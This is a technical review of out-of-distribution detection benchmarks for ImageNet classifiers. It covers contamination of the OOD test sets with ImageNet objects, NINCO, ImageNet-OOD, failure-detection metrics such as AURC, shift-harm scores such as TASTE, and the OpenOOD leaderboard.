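MOS, the detector introduced with the four test sets, sorts the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants, and adds an "others" class to each group. It flags an image as out-of-distribution if "others" gets a high probability in every group. When all three detectors started from the same pre-trained BiT network, mean FPR95 over the four sets was 40% for MOS, 71% for energy and 77% for MSP. Many later papers adopted the four sets, which became the usual out-of-distribution test for ImageNet classifiers.

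### How ID objects got into the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the OOD images in eleven such datasets were actually OOD. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. They inspected about 400 random images from each dataset and ignored the unclear ones. The share of images containing ImageNet objects ranged from 2.5% in the iNaturalist plant dataset to 59.5% in Places.

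Some of this contamination comes from the choice of classes. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay", so nearly every hayfield picture is ID. The same is true of corn fields in Places, because ImageNet has a class for corn, and of the "honeycombed" pattern in Textures, because ImageNet has a class for honeycomb. The largest group in Species, a set of wildlife photographs, is fungi, which largely coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Bitterwolf and colleagues did not inspect SUN, but Huang and Li's list of SUN classes also includes hayfield, corn field and ocean, so SUN probably has much the same problem as Places.

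Other images contain ImageNet objects incidentally. The class "sky" is not in ImageNet-1K, but some pictures of the sky show a plane, which is an ImageNet-1K object. A picture of a table knife often includes a plate, and the stripes in a "striped" texture may belong to a zebra. Comparing class names cannot catch these cases. Even after another group removed four overlapping patterns from Textures, including the honeycombs, 20% of the remaining images contained ID objects.

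Class names can also be misleading. Five of the audited datasets draw on ImageNet-21k and its WordNet classes. Most pictures in the "police dog" class show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. The class looks safe to include because WordNet doesn't list "police dog" as a broader or narrower term for any other dog class.

### What contamination does to the scores

Suppose a share c of an "OOD" set really contains ID objects. The detector accepts a share a of those images, and a share F of the images that are truly OOD. The benchmark then reports

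Measured FPR95 = c·a + (1 − c)·F

A perfect detector has F = 0. If it accepts the contaminated images at the same 95% rate as other ID images, its measured FPR95 is 0.95c, which is about 57% on Places.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares the full datasets with the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released. It uses EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and reports the best of 21 OOD scores for each set. In the table, SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from ImageNet-21k classes that are close in meaning to ImageNet-1K classes, and OpenImage-O contains general photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.

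| OOD set | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector (0.95c) | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

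Cleaning lowered FPR95 on all eleven datasets, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. But on five of the six full sets in the table, EVA02-L has a lower FPR95 than the perfect detector, which is possible only because it rejects many images that contain ID objects. Some of those objects are small or in the background, so they are harder to recognise than the main subject of a typical ImageNet photograph. A detector can therefore get a low FPR95 on the full Places set either by catching OOD scenes or by overlooking ID objects.

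On seven of the eleven datasets, the detector with the lowest FPR95 also differed between the full set and the cleaned sample. Each cleaned sample has only 151 to 383 images, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use individual pictures to show how a better classifier can score worse. They compared a ViT with ResNet-50, an older and weaker convolutional network, using MSP. For both networks, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images was a confidence of 38%. One picture from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, and the ViT recognised it with confidence above the threshold, which the benchmark counts as a false positive. ResNet-50's confidence was below the threshold, which counts as a correct rejection. In a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, the ViT recognised some oranges in the background. ResNet-50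 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with confidence below the threshold, so this also counts as a correct rejection.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when two scores share a network. With a ViT on the Places sample, MSP and Mahalanobis distance had nearly equal FPR95s of 59.5% and 58.3%. After cleaning, the figures were 39.9% and 32.0%. The gap was smaller before cleaning mainly because fewer than half of the images were truly OOD. Mahalanobis distance also correctly accepted slightly more of the images that cleaning removed (about 74%, against 71% for MSP, estimated from the published rates), and the original sample counted these as errors.

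Some would object to a detector accepting the flying fox image because it contains oranges. A user who wants to know which animal is in the picture would be better served by a warning than by the answer "orange". Bitterwolf and colleagues reply in effect that existing evaluations already assume that no ID object is visible in an OOD image, and that a benchmark should satisfy its own assumption. The objection applies only to incidental contamination, since there is no reason to want a warning for a hayfield labelled "hay".

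### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, to replace the contaminated datasets. They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest from the web or from other collections of food, indoor objects and scenes. They consulted WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to make sure that each candidate class lay outside ImageNet-1K.

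They then looked at every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind, they displayed a ViT's top five ImageNet predictions next to each image. They removed the image if any ID object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the OOD object itself was missing, as in pictures of animal tracks.

An ImageNet class often has several names, and for borderline classes they required that an OOD image fit none of them. One class, for example, has the names "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species. They would not use a Sumatran orangutan as OOD, because it fits "orangutan" even though it does not fit the scientific name. The northern elephant seal qualifies as OOD because it is not a sea lion, which has visible ears.

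Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the FPR95 for each class as well as the mean over the 64 classes. The best combination in their study, Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, had a mean FPR95 of 27.5%, against 51.9% for MSP on the same network. Few classes were near 27.5%. In about a third of the classes the detector accepted 5% of the images or fewer, and in 17 it accepted more than half.

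| NINCO class | Images accepted by ViT with Mahalanobis distance | ImageNet class it was often confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | carbonara |

Many people would also mistake the fur seal for a sea lion, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel. However, a ViT that classified images into the ImageNet-21k classes, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of the fur seal pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

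The class results also show that a score can appear better overall but do worse on individual classes. Mahalanobis distance accepted 80% of the pictures of high heels, while MSP accepted 47%. A developer who expects a particular kind of OOD input would learn more from the results on the most similar NINCO classes than from the mean.

### Black, white and noise images

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", a term from software engineering for small checks of a single function. Each has 400 synthetic images of one kind, such as all black, all white, one shade of grey, coloured stripes, random noise or blurred noise. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce similar pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution, and reporting the number of failed tests separately. A complete failure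 on black images would barely change an average that included natural photographs.

Many detectors failed, including some that did well on NINCO. One was ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the feature vector lies from the main directions of the training features. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, ViM had a mean FPR95 of 41.5% on NINCO, better than MSP's 47.2%. But ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. With the ViT, ViM rejected black images but accepted all white ones. Mahalanobis distance passed these tests with the ViT but accepted all the black, white and grey images with ConvNeXt.

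ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A score based on the angle between an image's features and the class means was more reliable and failed more than one on only seven networks. A distance score fails on a blank image if the network gives the image features close to those of some class, and training on photographs doesn't prevent that. A few blank images are enough to check for this problem before deployment.

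### Pre-training and accuracy

With MSP, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet-1K generally had a lower FPR95 on NINCO. This relation largely disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues used whichever of their OOD scores worked best for each network. The type of pre-training then mattered more.

| Network | Pre-training before ImageNet-1K | Accuracy | Mean FPR95, MSP | Mean FPR95, best score |
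|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B, DeiT III version | ImageNet-21k labels, different training recipe | 86.7% | 61.8% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B | captioned pictures (CLIP) | 86.6% | 61.9% | 49.1% |
| ViT-B | captioned pictures, then most of ImageNet-21k | 87.2% | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k labels | 82.3% | 67.8% | 40.7% |
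| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million web images (noisy student) | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% |

The two ViTs pre-trained only on ImageNet-21k labels differ by 20 points, and the more accurate one is worse at OOD detection. BiT is the least accurate pre-trained network in the table, yet its FPR95 with the best score is the third lowest. The two ViTs had the same pre-training labels, so the presence of OOD classes among those labels, discussed above for the CIFAR pair, cannot explain the difference between them. Their training recipes differ in several ways, and we cannot tell from this comparison which of those differences matters. The last column is somewhat optimistic because the best score for each network was chosen on the test data.

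Part of the variation comes from the score. The ViT's 27.5% in the table's last column depends on Mahalanobis distance, which did worse than MSP on several other networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) proposes scaling each feature vector to length one before measuring the distance. This beat the ordinary distance on all five OOD sets tested with three pre-trained networks, including DeiT III. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the same score with EVA02-L and got an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO. Better features and a better score have therefore reduced the error on NINCO considerably since 2023, and ID contamination cannot explain the gain.

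### Limits of the repair

NINCO is free of known ID objects, but it isn't a sample of the OOD images a deployed system would meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and challenging classes, and they point out that nobody can draw a random sample from everything that might turn up. More than half of the classes are living things from iNaturalist and Species. Since every class has equal weight, replacing a few classes such as fur seals and newts with easier ones would lower the mean FPR95 for every detector and could change the ranking. Some classes are also small. The horse hoof clam has only 31 images, so each image changes the FPR95 for that class by about three points.

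NINCO's strict rules keep the test fair by excluding images on which reasonable people might disagree, but real inputs include such images. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how a detector would treat a Sumatran orangutan, or a picture in which an ID object is barely visible. Most of its images also come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might respond to a difference in style, a problem that ImageNet-OOD points out.

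Cleaning the OOD images also leaves any errors in the ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD objects among the ImageNet-1K validation images, which benchmarks use as ID data. They started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using an AI-written description, reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly show something outside ImageNet-1K. One shows a Denison barb, a tropical fish, but is labelled "electric ray".

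These 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, so they have little effect on a threshold that rejects 5% of it. When they were used as a separate OOD set, EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of them even with its best score, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. They had already misled ImageNet's human labellers, so 65.0% is not a typical error rate for OOD inputs. It does suggest that the NINCO rate would be too optimistic for objects that closely resemble an ID class. The 655 images also come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector can't use differences in source to tell them apart.

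### Continued use of the contaminated sets

The contamination is well known. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of industrial images, describes both kinds of contamination and names NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as remedies. But recent papers still use the old test sets. *DAVIS* (2026) averages its ImageNet results over SUN, Places, Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses Huang and Li's selection from Places and calls it a widely adopted benchmark.

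Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested on all four original sets, NINCO and another hard set. Using frozen DINOv2 features and the nearest-neighbour score, they got a mean FPR95 of 29.3% on the original four and took this as a sign of room for improvement. The audit makes this doubtful, because a perfect detector that accepted the contaminated images at the usual 95% rate would have an FPR95 of about 2% on the plants, 24% on Textures and 57% on Places. Its mean over the four sets would be 21% if SUN were completely clean, and 35% if SUN were as contaminated as Places. A new method that lowers the mean from 29% to 20% may therefore be getting worse at recognising ImageNet objects.

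Other recent papers have replaced only some of their contaminated test sets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, where contamination is low or absent, but also Textures and SSB-hard. A perfect detector would appear to be wrong on about 40% of the images in SSB-hard.

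## ImageNet-OOD: new classes, changes of style and the classifier's own errors

Even without ImageNet objects, an OOD set usually differs from the ID set in style as well as in class, because the images come from different collections. Pictures on a nature website, for example, may have different framing and lighting from those in ImageNet. A detector can get a high AUROC by reacting to these differences in style, whether or not it responds to the new object. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that existing detectors rely mostly on covariate shift, although their designers meant them to detect semantic shift.

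Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate new classes from changes of style. Their OOD set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, such as toothbrush, skyscraper and fried egg. All the images come from ImageNet-21k, which also contains the ID dataset, ImageNet-1K. Both datasets were collected in the same way, so the OOD images should differ from the ID images in little besides class.

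### How Yang and colleagues chose the classes

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD mostly by removing classes that might not be OOD. They dropped the ImageNet-1K classes and all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. They removed "frozen dessert", for instance, because ice cream is an ID class. They also dropped everything under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories and misses many relations between them. For example, it does not list "herbivore" as a broader term for "cattle". The resulting set has no animals, although the published list still includes nine occupations, such as astronaut and nurse.

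Another rule accounts for the possibility that a classifier has learned broader categories than its class names suggest. If the only ID classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the classifier may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably an unusual member of a known class. Yang and colleagues therefore widened each ImageNet-1K class to the broadest category that still distinguished it from the others, and excluded candidates that fell inside it.

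The ImageNet-OOD team resolved the remaining cases by eye. Checking 5,074 candidates against all 1,000 ID classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they compared only classes with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as "microwave" and "coffee maker", which left 13,831 pairs. They rejected "viola" because people cannot reliably tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and "aqualung" because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is an ID class.

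The selection took 20 hours and a final review took six, which is too little time to search the background of every picture for ID objects. Many of the classes are dishes, such as sushi and French toast, and people often photograph food on a plate, which is an ImageNet-1K class. By the standard Bitterwolf and colleagues applied to NINCO, some of these images are probably contaminated. The two sets also test different things. For example, ImageNet-OOD has no counterpart to NINCO's fur seal, which detectors mistake for a sea lion.

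### Results with and without a change of source

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. This report has not yet described three of them. Maximum cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH-B sets small feature values to zero and all the others to one shared value. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 13 networks. The ID images in the last column come from ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos.

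| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
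| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from outside ImageNet, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM matched MSP and ASH-B did slightly worse. The best method there, maximum cosine, beat MSP by only 0.9 points.

Style may not be the whole reason, because the two OOD sets also have different classes, and those in ImageNet-OOD may be harder to detect. But when Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the newer scores disagreed most with MSP, they found that ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B to pictures that resemble text. ViM's tendency was more pronounced in OpenImage-O, where many images seem to come from a different domain.

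### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

Every score in the last column is below 50%, so each detector usually ranks a cartoon of a known animal as less familiar than a photograph of a new object. MSP comes closest to chance. With sketches of ImageNet classes as the ID data, MSP had an AUROC of 46.4% and the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 26.3%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how many correct answers each detector would discard with its threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. MSP rejected 18% of the ordinary ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and 42% of the correctly labelled ImageNet-R images. ViM rejected 22% and 69%, and nearest neighbours 58% and 83%.

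One possible explanation is that the ImageNet-R images look less like the training photographs than the ImageNet-OOD images do. To control for this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate collection. They split both sets into 100 groups by distance and fitted a line for each set relating distance to AUROC. For energy, the line started at 85.0–87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5–77.9% for ImageNet-OOD (95% confidence intervals). ViM and ReAct also showed a clear gap, but the two intervals for MSP overlapped. The newer scores thus reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a new class, even at a similar distance. This result depends on whether the second network's features are a fair measure of visual similarity.

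Yang and colleagues illustrate the same sensitivity with a single photograph of an ostrich, chosen to make the point. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and all the scores ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy score now ranked the photograph above only 83.7% of those images, and ViM and ReAct ranked it above about 61%.

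Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no distribution, so no image is more in-distribution than another and every AUROC should be near 50%. The AUROCs were near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors consistently flagged blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and scored noisy ones as more in-distribution than the originals. Their scores therefore depend partly on simple image statistics that have nothing to do with training.

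The check also supports the design of ImageNet-OOD, since its images have no simple statistical signature that an untrained network can detect. Untrained networks tended to score ImageNet-R images as familiar, but trained networks score them as unfamiliar, so the bias against cartoons and paintings must come from training.

### Should a detector flag a cartoon dog?

Researchers disagree about whether low scores for restyled images are a fault, so the same score on the same cartoon can count as a success in one paper and an error in another. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes work that treats all such images as OOD and work that divides them into ID and OOD. Zhang and colleagues count them all as ID in their full-spectrum tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ImageNet-R as a shift that a detector should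 catch.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, treat the task as failure detection, in which the detector should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly. The detector should therefore reject the cartoon dog if the classifier labels it "cat", but accept it if the label is correct. It should also reject ordinary ID photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and all images of new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly.

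In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor exists to catch wrong predictions, and that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is only a rough substitute, since OOD has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which step the images become OOD, but every prediction can still be scored as right or wrong.

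They also tested a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD sets with two convolutional networks. Even on the tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because it accepts every ID image, including the misclassified ones. The ResNet-34 above would misclassify 630 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the test adds 10,000 OOD images, a perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. OOD inputs are much rarer in many real uses. If they made up 1% of all inputs, the same detector would catch only 14% of the errors.

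### Risk and coverage

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a similar case. Many papers on OOD detection say that their purpose is to prevent silent failures, and then test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. Jaeger and colleagues instead propose the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. For n inputs in order of falling score, let e_i be 1 if the classifier gets the i-th input wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

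Risk after accepting k inputs = (e_1 + … + e_k) / k

AURC = the average of these risks for k = 1, …, n

A lower AURC is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest score, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest score, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A second classifier that makes two errors and gives them the two lowest scores has an AURC of 0.21. AUROC would be 100% for both perfect rankings because, unlike AURC, it doesn't depend on the number of errors. Pairing a detector with a worse classifier whose mistakes are easy to spot therefore cannot improve its AURC.

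Jaeger and colleagues' FD-Shifts benchmark covers ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses of known classes, and new classes. It includes a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and the Mahalanobis score that Fort and colleagues had used on the CIFAR pair. The table gives this transformer's AURC × 1,000 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

| Test data | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
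|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |

Mahalanobis distance was best on the new classes and worse than MSP everywhere else. The figures in the last row are high because the classifier gets every CIFAR-10 image wrong. The test includes all 10,000 of them, so even a perfect ranking would give about 170. For that row, Jaeger and colleagues left out misclassified ID images so that the result would reflect only new-class detection.

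Across all their datasets, MSP or a version of it averaged over several randomized passes was best or nearly best at detecting everything except new classes. Averly and Chao also found that MSP often beat newer scores at detecting misclassified images of known classes, both ordinary and restyled. The more accurate a classifier was on restyled images, the easier it was to detect its remaining errors on them.

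Improving robustness therefore improves failure detection, and vice versa. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that, for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, covariate shift in images of known classes makes it harder to separate the network's errors from its correct answers, and known classes from new ones.

### Why MSP and the maximum logit change places

On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit has a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for new-class detection, 80.5% to 79.8%. For failure detection, MSP scores higher, 86.9% to 84.1%. The reversal seems odd at first, because a detector should reject every ImageNet-OOD image in both tests.

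The difference comes from the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which new-class detection should accept and failure detection should reject. Yang and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each pair of groups.

| Should score higher | Should score lower | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID | ImageNet-OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misclassified ID | ImageNet-OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% |
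| Correctly classified ID | Misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% |

If a is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for new-class detection is

a × (AUROC for correctly classified ID) + (1 − a) × (AUROC for misclassified ID)

With an accuracy of 76%, this gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit is slightly worse on correctly classified images, and its whole advantage comes from giving higher scores to misclassified ones. Energy scores follow the same pattern.

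Hendrycks and colleagues designed the maximum logit to do roughly this with images such as one of a terrier that could be any of several breeds. Accepting such an image is right if the aim is to find new classes, because a terrier is a known kind of object, but wrong if the aim is to catch errors, because the classifier may well have picked the wrong breed.

### What failure detection leaves out

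A team that maintains a classifier may want to find new classes, so that it can collect images of objects missing from its label set and add them as classes. A misclassified terrier would not belong in that collection, because terriers are already in the label set. Yang and colleagues cite growing interest in systems that keep learning after deployment as a reason to continue measuring new-class detection separately.

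Failure detection also counts lucky guesses as correct predictions. If a photograph is so dark that nothing is visible, a cat-and-dog classifier will still be right about half the time. Flagging all such photographs is sensible, but failure detection counts about half of the flags as false alarms. Guérin and colleagues raise a related question when they ask whether a dog in a badly overexposed picture should keep its label.

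A further objection is that the correct decision now depends on the classifier. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that the criteria for rejecting data may then vary widely between models, even on the same dataset. That dependence is reasonable for a team monitoring one model, but less convenient for someone who wants to check incoming data before choosing a model, or to share one detector among several.

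### Evidence on transformers

The main ImageNet-OOD results are averages over convolutional networks such as ResNets and DenseNets, and include no transformers. This matters because the ranking of scores depends on the network. Mahalanobis distance was 15 points worse than MSP in those results, but far better than MSP on NINCO when Bitterwolf and colleagues used a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues used two vision transformers with ImageNet-OOD and found that even a classifier trained on both ID and OOD features could not fully separate the two.

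We cannot tell from NINCO how much of the ViT's advantage comes from style, because most of its images come from outside ImageNet. The CIFAR pair is a better test because both datasets have the same resolution and style. On that pair, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on ViTs both in Fort and colleagues' experiments and in FD-Shifts. At least some of the gain from feature-based scores on transformers therefore seems to come from detecting new classes, although the ViTs had learned many of those classes in pre-training.

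Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, extended the FD-Shifts protocol to 22 scores. On fine-tuned ViTs, scores based on the softmax probabilities were again the best at finding misclassified ID images. The best scores for detecting OOD images were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared the OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so a score could not do better by accepting the classifier's errors. But the OOD images were house numbers, textures and scenes from other collections, and the change of style could have made them easier to detect.

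A study of driving scenes suggests that transformers can also respond more readily to style than to new objects. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested Swin-B, a vision transformer, trained only on ImageNet. The model was competitive with more broadly trained models at detecting fog and rain but clearly worse at detecting unfamiliar objects, with an FPR95 of 53% on artificially inserted ones.

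Rounding can also distort comparisons with MSP on transformers. 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, so many confident predictions tie. Jaeger and colleagues found this on 82% of CIFAR-10 test images with a ViT, against 1.5% with a convolutional network, because the ViT was more confident. With 64 bits, the AUROC of MSP for separating the ViT's correct answers from its errors rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 0.2 points. Some published gains over MSP on transformers may therefore be partly due to rounding.

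None of the work described here repeats the full ImageNet-OOD comparison on a range of transformers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers another way to control for style with image-text models. It splits the ImageNet classes into ID and OOD groups, and the images in either group can be ordinary or restyled.

### Harmful and harmless shift

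*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies the same distinction to whole streams of data, where a team wants to know whether a change is hurting its model. It studies tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, including bank marketing and hospital readmission, the data had shifted but accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, energy and MSP all detected the shift with an AUROC of at least 90%, so a team using any of them would have received a strong alarm about a change that did little damage.

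*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found the same mismatch in tumour images from two new sites. The images from both sites differed greatly from those from the original site, but the model's performance dropped substantially at only one new site.

Several methods try to estimate directly how much a shift harms a model's performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes how Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors and watch for a rise in the predicted errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents an alarm for excessive rises in a model's average loss, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*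 (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues reproduce an observed shift on older data with known labels and measure the model's performance on it. They distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline, because only the fault needs repair.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build the distinction into a score for single inputs. Let p be the density of the training inputs and f one output of the classifier, usually the probability of its predicted class. The score starts from

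L(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f gives the changes to the input that would raise f fastest, and ∇log p points towards more typical inputs. The term Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f, makes the average of L exactly zero on the training distribution. If the inputs instead come from a density q, the average becomes

−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x) / p(x))]

This is zero if the shift, however large, moves inputs only in directions that do not affect the classifier's output. It can be large even for a small shift if the classifier is sensitive to the direction of that shift.

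Kozyra and Reinert first tested the TASTE score on a network that had learned to subtract one number from another. Adding the same amount to both numbers, which leaves the answer unchanged, barely changed the score. Moving the numbers in opposite directions produced large errors and a large score. A score based only on density was nearly the same for both shifts. They then tested TASTE on a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. Moving a digit sideways affected neither accuracy nor the TASTE score, while rotating it lowered accuracy and raised the score.

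The benchmark results are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, an extended version of TASTE had the highest overall AUROC, 79.9%, against 76.1% for Mahalanobis distance. Judging by the published averages, two-thirds of the weight in the overall score went to images altered to fool the classifier. On house numbers, textures and scenes, the extended version reached 84.9%, while ViM reached 94.3%. The benchmark also counted every altered image as OOD, whether or not the classifier got it wrong, so it did not test whether the score tracks harm.

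The formula also suggests that TASTE may miss some images of new classes. If a classifier labels an airplane "dog" with a probability very close to 1, that probability barely changes when the pixels do, so both terms of L(x) are usually small, as they are for an ordinary picture of a dog. TASTE also needs a second network to estimate ∇log p, and Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that they have no simple test of whether the estimate is accurate enough. Their image experiments used only convolutional classifiers.

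## OpenOOD: a shared leaderboard and the stability of its rankings

The tests described so far use different ID data, OOD data and networks, which makes it hard to compare detectors across papers. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from the main machine-learning and vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. Others had used OOD images with obvious resizing artifacts, which make detection trivial.

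OpenOOD provides fixed data splits, shared code and a public leaderboard. Version 1, released in 2022, mostly covered small image collections and used a single training run per method. It also let some methods train on outliers from classes that reappeared in the OOD test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the classes used for training outliers out of the OOD test, adds large-scale tests on ImageNet and covers about 40 methods.

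### How version 1.5 works

The four ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained ResNet-50 from the torchvision library. For each of the other three, they train a ResNet-18 three times and average the results. All detectors that only compute a score from a trained classifier therefore use the same networks on each dataset.

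OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark uses 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images as in-distribution data. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. The headline figures are the mean AUROC across the datasets in each group, so NINCO's 5,879 images count as much as SSB-hard's 49,000.

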